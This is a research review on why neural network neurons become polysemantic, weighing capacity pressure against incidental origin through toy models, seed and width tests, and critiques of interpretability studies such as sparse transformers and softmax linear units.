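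In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation requires random variation, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity for changes to build on one another, but not populations or reproduction. One example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but stopping each wheel once it shows the right letter cuts this to about ten minutes. This works with a single lock that has no offspring. Arthur also counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, because the weights carry over from step to step and change less as the loss approaches its minimum.

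Arthur concedes that the variation in gradient descent isn't random, since the gradient directs it, and compares this to selective breeding. This direction helps us because a researcher can record the gradient at every step and see which part of the loss it came from, whereas a biologist has to infer why a trait spread.

Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer. This is too broad for polysemanticity, because gradient descent also stops at poor solutions, such as the polygons in the toy model that leave some features out, and whatever keeps a network stuck there would count as an adaptation. A test of whether polysemanticity is an adaptation has to be based on whether it is beneficial instead.

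The lack of a population matters even less in the incidental model. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) suggests that gradient descent in a network with far more weights than it needs is a process of variation and selection inside a single system. The winner-take-all dynamic, in which training eliminates all but one of a feature's weights, fits this well.

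*The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) likens training to an individual's development through experience, and the architecture and much of the initialisation to the products of evolution. On this comparison, a trained network would resemble corals that grow into a good shape without being selected for that shape. "Adaptation" would lose its Darwinian meaning, but we could still ask whether a trait arose because it lowered the loss.

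Noise is a more important difference. Kim explains that drift outweighs selection when the product of the effective population size and the strength of selection is small. A similar relationship holds in training. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes how each step estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data, so sampling noise dominates when the gradient is weak or the sample is small. But drift can make a harmful variant permanent, whereas noise in training can also free a network from a poor solution. Training on smaller samples might therefore remove a slightly harmful collision.

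Training also has an explicit goal, which biology lacks. Kim points out that a neuroscientist can always propose some goal that makes a neural code look efficient. Horace Barlow, who proposed that sensory neurons compress their input, later decided that he had overemphasised compression and that redundancy was important too, and he credited natural selection both times. The claim that a network shares neurons because sharing helps has to be checked against the loss function used to train the network, and it can turn out to be false. It is false for benign collisions, because the arrangements with and without sharing have the same loss.

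### Evidence from training history

*Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the finished network is enough to tell the two origins apart, or whether we also need to know what happened during training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra makes the general case for studying training. She accepts that gradient descent isn't literally evolution, but thinks that people who study only finished networks are prone to the same just-so stories as people who study only living animals. She says some claims need no history, such as that a neuron activates for a certain property. By that standard, the finished network is enough to show that unit 55 of InceptionV1 responds to cats and cars, but not that it does so because the network ran out of neurons.

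In her own work, she and her coauthors found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. Before they could say that models get trapped in a cluster, they had to rule out that one cluster was just an earlier stage of training. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more tied to it, although some others moved to the better one. A polysemantic neuron could likewise be a stage that longer training would undo.

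In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra sorts evidence into observational, correlational and causal, and asks whether each kind comes from finished models or from their development. Her example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads (components that pass information between words) specialise in grammatical relations, such as between a verb and its subject.

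| Kind of evidence | Finished models | Training history |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | BERT has specialised heads and also handles grammar well | The heads specialised abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards |
| Correlational | Across 25 models with different seeds, specialisation had no significant correlation with loss or grammar scores | She gives no result of this kind |
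| Causal | Removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others | Suppressing specialisation during training kept grammar scores poor, and promoting it made them rise earlier |

In finished models, the heads seem to matter when researchers remove them but not when they compare models trained from different seeds. Saphra notes that removing a structure can do damage even if it is vestigial, because the rest of the network has become entangled with it. The training experiments give stronger evidence of a link between the heads and grammar, although neither suppressing nor promoting the heads throughout training improved the model in the long run.

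These experiments changed the trait and measured its effect. To find out why a trait exists, it's better to change its supposed benefit and see whether the trait still forms. Saphra gives the example of the prinia, an African bird. Each female lays eggs with her own pattern of markings, which helps her recognise eggs that cuckoo finches leave in her nest. Naturalists first thought the markings were camouflage. When bird species with patterned eggs spread to islands without such parasites, they gradually lose the patterns. The corresponding experiment for polysemanticity is to remove the capacity pressure or the L1 penalty and see which neurons are still polysemantic.

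*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) distinguishes between giving neurons negative initial biases, which can change the solution training reaches, and adding an L1 penalty, which changes which solutions have a low loss. If a new starting point alone removes polysemantic neurons without raising the loss, the network didn't need them.

Few researchers work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that most interpretability research still treats the trained model as static. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra coauthored, adds that researchers who study a phenomenon across random seeds usually treat the differences between seeds as noise to average away. A study of incidental polysemanticity would need to explain those differences. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share training checkpoints, and that researchers can even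 more rarely compare several training runs of a large model.

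## How can the two origins be told apart in a trained network?

A single shared neuron looks the same under both accounts, so the evidence has to come from comparing many neurons or several training runs. The accounts differ in their predictions about how sharing changes with width, whether it repeats across random seeds, which features share a neuron, how often those features occur together, and when in training the sharing begins.

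### Where the predictions differ

Suppose researchers train a layer that has to store 256 features at several widths. If neurons share features because of capacity pressure, a layer of 192 neurons needs 64 of them to carry an antipodal pair, and sharing should stop at 256 neurons, where every feature has room. If sharing arises by chance, the n²/(4m) law of incidental polysemanticity, for n features and m neurons, implies that 64 neurons should still hold two features at a width of 256, and 32 should at 512. Sharing that drops to zero at some width therefore points to capacity pressure, while a gradual decline points to chance.

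This comparison works only if the number of features stays fixed. A real network probably has more useful features available than it represents, so it can use new neurons for rarer ones. If the number of features n grows in proportion to the width m, the compression account predicts that capacity pressure never eases and the polysemantic share of the layer stays the same. The byproduct account predicts the same result, because n²/(4m) is then also a constant share of the m neurons. Researchers would have to fix the number of features through the training data, which is easy with synthetic data but hard with text.

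Another test is to train the network twice from different random seeds and see whether the same features pair up. In the incidental model with 256 features and 256 neurons, any given pair ends up on the same neuron with probability 1/512, so two runs with 64 shared neurons each should have about 0.12 pairs in common on average. If the same pairs keep turning up, chance in the initial weights can't be the reason. Low overlap doesn't rule out capacity pressure, though. With 192 neurons and interchangeable features, capacity pressure also produces 64 pairs, and because every pairing has the same loss, the expected overlap between two runs is again about 0.12.

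A more informative test is whether important features share neurons less often than unimportant ones. Under capacity pressure, the most important features get their own dimensions. In the example with 192 neurons, the 128 least important features should share in every run, even if their partners change. In the incidental model, importance multiplies the feature benefit of all of a feature's weights by the same factor. This changes how fast the largest weight comes to dominate but not which weight it is, so important features should share about as often as unimportant ones. Researchers can estimate a feature's importance in a trained network by removing its direction and recording how much the loss rises. Removing the whole neuron would also damage the other feature that shares it.

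Capacity pressure should also make neuron sharing depend on how often features occur together, as it did in the toy models, although the direction of the effect varied there. The incidental model pairs features without regard to co-occurrence, but training may later separate some pairs that often occur together. The surviving pairs should therefore co-occur about as often as random pairs, or less, so only an excess of co-occurrence would count against the incidental model. Even an excess would be hard to interpret, because features that often occur together, such as wheels and headlights, tend to be related, and a neuron that responds to both may not be polysemantic.

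The last difference is timing. In the incidental model, the winning neuron is ahead from the start, so a researcher could use the initial weights to predict which neurons will probably end up with two features. Under capacity pressure, a feature's weight in an occupied dimension grows at a rate roughly proportional to the feature's importance and frequency, so common and important features are represented first and others later share their dimensions.

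To tell the two origins apart, researchers would have to follow individual features during training. Measuring the total amount of polysemanticity over time isn't enough, because random initial weights make every neuron respond to a mixture of features at first, and that mixture can shrink under either account. Researchers could also swap the initial weights of an important feature and an unimportant one before training. If the important feature then shares a neuron in place of the unimportant one, the initial weights caused the sharing.

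### Counting polysemantic neurons

All these tests require deciding which neurons are polysemantic, and existing measures define the term differently. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits a neuron's top examples into groups, adds up the vectors that represent the examples in each group, and scores how much the sums differ. In a user study, this score did better than an alternative that measured how much clearer each group was on its own.

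Agreement with human judgment is a weaker check than it seems, because people easily find patterns. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the inputs that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as the top inputs of trained neurons did.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tries to correct for chance. For each channel in two late stages of ResNet-50, Gupta and Kumar collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, turned them into vectors with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five clusters. They scored how well the clusters separate, how closely they match the image classes, and how much better each cluster fits its best text description than the next best. They then compared each score with its value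 on randomised data and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means chance. Their index is the product of the three numbers, so a neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125.

The index distinguished later-stage neurons from the random baseline almost perfectly, and it was higher for them than for earlier-stage neurons. Gupta and Kumar also replaced the image patch that most activated a neuron with other patches. Patches that matched one of the neuron's clusters raised its activation more than control patches did.

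However, the correction for cluster separation has a flaw. Gupta and Kumar create the randomised data by rotating all the vectors together. A rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so the clusters separate just as well as before. The corrected score should therefore be 0.5 for every neuron, apart from randomness in the clustering.

The correction for image classes shuffles which patch belongs to which cluster, but a channel that responds only to stripes could still pass this test if its clusters were zebras and tigers. Neurons in later stages also tend to be more closely related to the classes, which may explain part of the rise with depth. A better baseline would be the top patches of random directions in the same layer.

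Language models add another problem, because words can have several senses. For *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 words with at least two very different senses from texts that people had labelled by sense. They then compared neuron activations on four kinds of sentence pairs:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Both sentences use "bank" for the financial kind | One uses "bank" for the financial kind, the other for a river |
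| Different word | The sentences use synonyms | The sentences use unrelated words |

In all nine language models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word in different senses than for synonyms. The relative size of this gap is its ratio to the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and sense (the most similar) and pairs that share neither (the least similar). In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the influence of the word form weakens with depth but doesn't disappear.

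Shared word forms can inflate counts of polysemantic neurons. Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. That figure covers only words with several senses, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the flagged neurons are false alarms. Ait Hou and Hwa also adjusted the score for neurons that reliably detect a single word. In GPT-2, this removed the label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and from 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

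The confound could still mislead a study of width. However many neurons a model has, it must recognise the word "bank" before it can work out its sense, so some neurons in a very wide layer would probably still detect the word. Counting these neurons as polysemantic would produce a tail like the one the incidental account predicts.

### Compression in a small language model

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied compression under controlled conditions by training five-layer language models on short children's stories. In their main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and a gate called TopK forces them to specialise by setting all but the 8 largest activations to zero.

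A score called AutoInterp measured how easy the neurons were to describe. For each of 100 neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the texts that activated the neuron most, then used it to sort 20 other texts by whether they activated the neuron. Guessing gets half of them right. The table compares the sparse model with ordinary (dense) models, which have no gate.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share sorted correctly | 95% interval |
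|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

With 8,192 neurons per layer, the sparse model has enough neurons to reach its loss while keeping most of them easy to describe. The dense model has the same width, but its neurons remained hard to describe. This suggests that having enough neurons doesn't by itself make them monosemantic, which is a problem for a simple version of the capacity account.

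There are two reasons for caution. The wide dense model reached a lower loss, so it may have represented more features than the sparse one and still had too few neurons for them. A neuron that isn't polysemantic can also be hard to describe, for example if it responds weakly to almost everything.

To study compression directly, Korznikov and colleagues trained 1,024 dense neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer from the same input, then measured which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron was. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical dense neuron.

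One dense neuron drew mainly on four sparse neurons that responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the weights of the sparse neurons they combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the links. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Korznikov and colleagues interpret the difference between 20 and 150 as the expected signature of superposition, but most of it follows from the neuron counts. If 8,192 sparse neurons each link to 20 dense neurons, there are 163,840 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The 20 is more informative. If a dense copy with 8,192 neurons also spread each sparse neuron over 20 of its own, every dense neuron would still mix about 20 features, even with no shortage of neurons. The experiment used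 a copy of only one size, so it shows what polysemanticity looks like under compression but not whether compression is necessary for it.

The study also reports that pairs of sparse neurons that often fired together relied on more similar sets of dense neurons than pairs that tended not to. The average distance between the sets was 0.29 for the first group and 0.44 for the second, where 0 means identical sets and 1 means no overlap. Sparse neurons that share dense neurons therefore seem to fire together more often than chance would predict, which would be evidence against an accidental origin.

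However, the measure itself produces some of this effect. It links a sparse neuron to the dense neurons active on the same inputs, so two sparse neurons that always fired together would have a distance of zero, whatever the dense neurons had learned. A fairer comparison would use only inputs on which one of the two fires without the other.

All 35 language models in the main study started from the same seed, so they can't be used to answer the question about seeds. Timing is easier to study because Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints from every 10% of training.

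### Does loss fall with width as interference would predict?

Evidence of capacity pressure can also come from how a network's loss changes with width. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the loss comes from interference between such directions, doubling the width m should halve the loss.

According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues made this argument in 2025 for a toy model with strong superposition, and simulations supported it. Liu's group then fitted the loss of open language models against width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. At 0.91, doubling the width divides the loss by about 1.9 instead of 2.

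The measured and predicted values are close, but they differ by more than twice the stated margin. The prediction also depends on how often features occur. If feature frequencies follow a power law with a steep enough exponent α, the loss exponent in the toy model approaches 2(α − 1) instead. Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. The measured α for token frequencies is near 1, which fits the case where the loss should fall as 1/m.

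Liu and colleagues' result supports capacity pressure in one part of the network, the output head, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so the head's directions have to overlap. But the head reads from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the result is weak evidence about whether neurons in other layers are polysemantic because those layers lack room for their features. Larger language models also tend to differ in depth as well as width, which makes it harder to attribute the fall in loss to reduced interference.

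### Evidence on timing and seeds

Few studies track neurons through training. *TopK Language Models* (2025) does so for models with a similar gate, which keeps only the strongest activations. As training went on, the most selective neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens and meanings. One neuron, for example, ended up responding to "work" in nearly every layer. This specialisation is compatible with both accounts, and the gate encourages it much as an L1 penalty does.

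Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a sparse autoencoder to estimate the number of features in a small network learning to add numbers modulo 53. The estimate fell sharply when the network stopped merely memorising answers and began to generalise. They suggest that the network had stored the memorised answers in superposition and then reorganised. If so, capacity pressure can ease during training, and neuron sharing caused by that pressure may disappear. The prediction that such sharing appears late in training holds only if the set of useful features stays roughly the same.

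*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a code model's behaviour stabilised while the neurons that carried it kept changing. This would be hard to reconcile with the incidental model, in which a feature stays on the neuron that outcompetes the others for it, unless the drift only moves features that the initial weights did not tie to particular neurons.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* also says that a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues tracks how polysemanticity emerges in language models, but gives none of that paper's results. The reference needs checking before anyone relies on it, because *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* lists the wrong coauthors for *Incidental polysemanticity* in its bibliography.

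The evidence on seeds is also indirect. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early studies found few direct matches between neurons in separately trained networks, while later work found some neurons that recur across independently trained GPT-2 models. The recurring neurons correspond to interpretable features. This shows that training can favour giving the same feature a neuron in different runs, but not that it puts the same two unrelated features together in one neuron.

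*Signal in the Noise* reports pairs of features that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Some of these interference patterns occur in both models. Independent random weights would rarely produce the same pairs, so this is evidence that something common to both models shapes them. The cause could be capacity pressure that pairs features according to their importance and co-occurrence. It could also be a relation between the features that people miss, such as a shared word form or a tendency to appear in the same kind of text. Comparing several seeds of one model would remove the differences in architecture and training data, but it would still be necessary to rule out such relations.

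### The missing measurement

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues considered three explanations of polysemantic neurons: a rotated basis, redundancy that protects against noise in training, and superposition under capacity pressure. They concluded that nobody had measured how much each contributes in a trained model. They treated the incidental account separately, but its contribution is just as uncertain. The Sparse Transformer study, which appeared a month later, can't show how much of the polysemanticity in an ordinary network comes from compression, because its researchers imposed the compression.

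Experiments with dropout show why counting polysemantic neurons can't tell the two origins apart. Bereska and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout made neurons more polysemantic. In their own small networks, with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, dropout reduced the estimated number of features by up to half, and the effect was strongest in the narrowest networks. They suggest that dropout encourages redundant copies of features, which leave less room for other features. If that is right, a layer can become more polysemantic while representing fewer features. They describe these findings as preliminary.

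*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (November 2026) favours the rotated basis. It argues that polysemanticity follows from linear algebra, because the same activation vector can be written in many coordinate systems. It accepts that nonlinear functions "somewhat encourage" networks to align meanings with neurons, but notes that polysemantic neurons remain. The paper does not support this argument with a measurement. The argument also fits the paper's own example poorly, because the lipstick and boar neuron comes from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, where a ReLU privileges the axes.

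If rotation alone explained a layer's polysemanticity, some rotation of its activations would give every feature its own axis. No such rotation exists when the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. There is also none for a benign collision, because two features that point in opposite directions still lie on one line after any rotation. If no rotation separates the features, something else must cause some of the polysemanticity, but this doesn't show whether the other cause is capacity pressure or chance.

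## What does it cost to train a network with fewer polysemantic neurons?

One way to find out why neurons share features is to prevent the sharing and see whether the loss rises. If the sharing arose by chance, a network trained without it should do about as well. If it arose because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own, a network of the same size without sharing has to drop some features, and its loss should rise.

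The measured increase in loss overstates the effect of reducing polysemanticity if the intervention has side effects, such as making training harder or preventing a feature from using several neurons of its own. It understates the effect if the network keeps its shared features somewhere the researchers don't look, or if the features it drops are so rare that the loss barely changes. Finding no increase doesn't prove that the sharing arose by chance, because a network can also undo a rotated basis without increasing the loss. The result also depends on whether networks of "the same size" have the same number of neurons, nonzero weights, or computations.

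### Starting with negative biases

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tested this on 512 synthetic features, each present in one input out of 64. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one ReLU layer had to recover their original values. The features were therefore in superposition in the input, but a layer of 1,024 neurons had enough neurons for two per feature. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

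Networks with 1,024 neurons reached nearly the same loss at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but their neurons were very different. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. A shortage of neurons can't explain this, because the same architecture reached nearly the same loss without features sharing neurons. The highly polysemantic neurons also don't look like the collisions of the incidental model, which join only two features and depend on an L1 penalty. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the networks with these neurons were computing.

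The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference by keeping a neuron off unless its input is strong. The researchers therefore started training with all biases near −1. A typical input to a neuron was only about ⅛ at first, so no neuron was active and the network could not learn. A small weight decay, which shrinks the biases at each step, moved them towards zero until neurons began to respond. The researchers turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks were minima of the ordinary loss. This method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate and did not raise the loss.

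About 65 polysemantic neurons remained when the input had 64 dimensions, compared with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128. Together they compute an almost linear function that raises each output slightly in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. A weak signal could be a real feature or interference, so the best guess for the feature's value is a little above zero. A 64-dimensional input carries only 64 independent linear signals, so more neurons would add little. These neurons are polysemantic because their task involves every feature, even though the layer has neurons to spare.

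Jermyn and colleagues then varied the width and compared the loss with and without negative initial biases:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with negative initial biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable from ordinary training |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

From 256 to 512 neurons, sharing neurons helped a little, as expected under capacity pressure. Above 512, it did slight harm, so at those widths it was a byproduct of training. They tentatively suggested that polysemanticity results from having too few neurons. But they also claimed that networks can become more monosemantic without performing worse, even with fewer neurons than features. Their comparison supports this claim only for the narrowest layers, where the intervention may have had less to change because the linear task alone can occupy about 65 neurons.

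The fraction of monosemantic neurons peaked when the layer had one neuron per feature. It was lower in wider layers partly because the extra neurons are less needed once every feature has its own. With 512 features, one neuron per feature makes up only 50% of a layer of 1,024. But the researchers also suspected that the fraction would have risen in the widest layers with more training. The number of monosemantic neurons there was still growing after the loss had levelled off, especially when some features were much rarer than others, because the network was still learning the rare features, which hardly affect the loss. Comparing networks by loss alone could therefore miss a large change in how they represent their rarest features.

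Monosemantic neurons also became rarer as each input contained more features, even with 1,024 neurons. The decline began at about 16 features per input, and almost none were left at 128, twice the input's dimension. In the basic toy model, common features tended to get their own dimensions. In this experiment, the input had already mixed the features together, and with so many present, no neuron could separate one cleanly from the rest.

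In another task, the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. More monosemantic networks reached a lower loss, but negative initial biases were no longer enough to produce them. Producing them also required a higher learning rate or slower weight decay. Ordinary training had settled on polysemantic solutions with a higher loss than others it could have reached.

The negative biases were also compared with an L1 penalty on the activations. The best penalised network was about as monosemantic, with a slightly higher task loss. A stronger penalty hurt performance, and a weaker one left more neurons polysemantic. With GeLU neurons, the negative biases worked well only near −1. All these tests used small networks and synthetic features, so they show that polysemanticity can be removed without hurting performance in that setting, but not that the same is true in a language model.

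### Adding neurons without adding weights

Wider layers need more computation, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues got a better result in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026) by first training a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and then splitting its neurons.

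One method splits a trained neuron in two. If the neuron reads 32 inputs, each new neuron reads 16 of them and keeps the trained weights. Both new neurons need output weights, so the method deletes the smallest weights in the network until the total number of weights is back to where it was. The split network is then trained further and compared with the original network trained for just as long.

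The first test used logical formulas like those of Adler and colleagues, but with four inputs per clause. In one example with eight clauses and eight neurons, the dense network classified 78.7% of test inputs correctly. Splitting each neuron so that a clause's inputs stayed together raised this to 99.4%, and splitting at random raised it to 88.7%.

Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to less competition for neurons, but eight neurons are enough for this formula. True inputs had values between 3 and 3.5 and false ones between 0 and 0.5, so the four inputs of a true clause add up to at least 12, and those of a false clause to at most 11. A neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −11 computes one clause exactly, and eight such neurons compute the formula. The dense network could have represented this solution, but training didn't find it, so splitting seems to have helped here by moving the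 network out of a poor solution.

Their measurements of feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each clause has to itself, point the same way. The table shows the total over all clauses, for networks that started with eight neurons:

| Clauses | Dense | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

The total capacity used can't exceed the number of clauses or the number of neurons. With eight clauses, the dense network used only about half of the available capacity, so the clauses didn't have to overlap. With 32 clauses, it used 7.7 of a possible 8, as expected under capacity pressure. The accuracy gains grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off.

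Part of the increase in capacity after splitting is automatic, because there are more neurons and copies of the same neuron share no inputs. Capacity also doesn't fully explain accuracy. With eight clauses, random splits had nearly as much capacity as clause-based splits but were consistently less accurate on these formulas.

A calculation by Kong and colleagues suggests why random splitting helps. Suppose each neuron becomes two that each read a random half of the inputs. A collision now requires one neuron to read all eight inputs of two clauses, which has a probability of about 1/2⁸. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. But each neuron has only about a 1/16 chance of reading all four inputs of a given clause. By their formula, about 41 original neurons are needed for a 95% chance that every one of eight clauses has a neuron that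 reads all its inputs. With eight original neurons, on average more than a third of the clauses would have no such neuron, which probably explains some of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

Splitting also helped image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, the classifier received image vectors from CLIP and reached these accuracies:

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split at random |
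|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The gain from splitting almost vanishes in wide layers, as expected if splitting relieves a shortage of neurons. It also grows with the number of classes. With 10 neurons, random splitting added 0.8 percentage points for 40 classes and 5.9 for 100. Groupings based on the trained weights did no better than random ones.

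This is good evidence that narrow classifiers are short of neurons rather than weights. It is weaker evidence that the gains come from neurons being less polysemantic, because for images Kong and colleagues measured how similar the neurons' weights were, not what the neurons responded to. Random splits in which copies of a neuron could read the same inputs did worse than the non-overlapping splits, and at large expansions they did worse than the dense network. Kong and colleagues attribute this to collisions, but overlapping splits can also discard some of a neuron's trained weights. The researchers did not test transformers.

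### Weight-sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a similar idea to small language models. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

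To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. They then counted the circuit's connections. At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

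The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

With the total number of parameters fixed, fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model had both smaller circuits and a lower loss. This agrees with the splitting experiments, where adding neurons without adding weights also helped. But Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little speed from scattered zeros. Cleaner neurons therefore require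 few extra nonzero weights, or even fewer in total, but far more computation.

It isn't clear how much of the higher loss comes from having fewer features share each neuron, because limiting a neuron to a few connections also restricts what it can compute, even if it represents only one feature. Gao and colleagues say their training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, so better training might reduce the extra loss.

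Some neurons were still polysemantic. A few parts of the quotation-mark circuit also responded to other things elsewhere in the training data, and in harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several neurons that had other uses too. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be inherently useful, or that layers with thousands of neurons are still too narrow. Both explanations assume capacity pressure, but the remaining polysemanticity could also be due to chance.

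They also required three quarters of the activations to be zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike weights in dense models.

### Features that move out of sight

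An earlier experiment shows how sharing can seem to disappear at no cost. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of language models at Anthropic to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Multiplying each input by its share makes strong neurons suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

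With this change alone, neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after the new function brought performance back to that of an ordinary model within 5% of the same size, for models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

Evaluators spent one or two minutes on the texts that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. Evaluators rated 60 neurons per model, so the increase in the 64-layer model is about five neurons and could be due to chance.

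However, the normalisation step may have let features spread over many neurons affect the rest of the network again. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and layer normalisation cancels any such common factor, so the rest of the network receives the same values as it would if the activation function were x · eˣ. A strong feature still suppresses weak ones, but when no strong feature is present, normalisation scales the weak activations back up, and the spread-out features can have an effect.

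One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they matched that description. After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he knew which examples were which. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their ratings in general, because the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it is monosemantic when highly active.

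"Softmax Linear Units" takes the drop in performance with its activation function, and the recovery after adding a normalisation step, as moderate evidence for superposition. Both fit capacity pressure, but the activation function also suppresses a feature spread over several neurons, even if no other feature uses those neurons. Part of the recovery could also come from easier training, which was the original reason for adding the normalisation step.

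### The trade-off curve

Lecomte and colleagues called for measurements of how performance trades off against polysemanticity. For a fixed number of neurons, these would show the lowest loss a network can reach at each level of polysemanticity. As polysemanticity falls below its level in an ordinary network, the lowest loss should stay the same while the neuron sharing being removed is incidental, and start to rise when removing more sharing means losing features.

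Existing experiments show only part of how loss changes with the number of polysemantic neurons. In the 1,024-neuron toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the learning rate changed the number of monosemantic neurons but hardly changed the loss. For language models, Gao and colleagues come closest, with a curve of loss against circuit size, but they hold the total number of parameters fixed and don't count polysemantic neurons. The Sparse Transformer study adds one comparison, in which the model with easily described neurons needed eight times as many neurons to match a dense model's loss. The softmax experiment provides a few data points at each model size, but they rely on ratings that miss weak activations.

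To measure the curve in a language model, researchers would have to vary the pressure against features sharing neurons while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and judge each neuron over its whole range of activations. They would also have to try several seeds and training methods at each level of pressure, because a single run may not reach the lowest possible loss.

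## What does a sparse autoencoder recover under each account?

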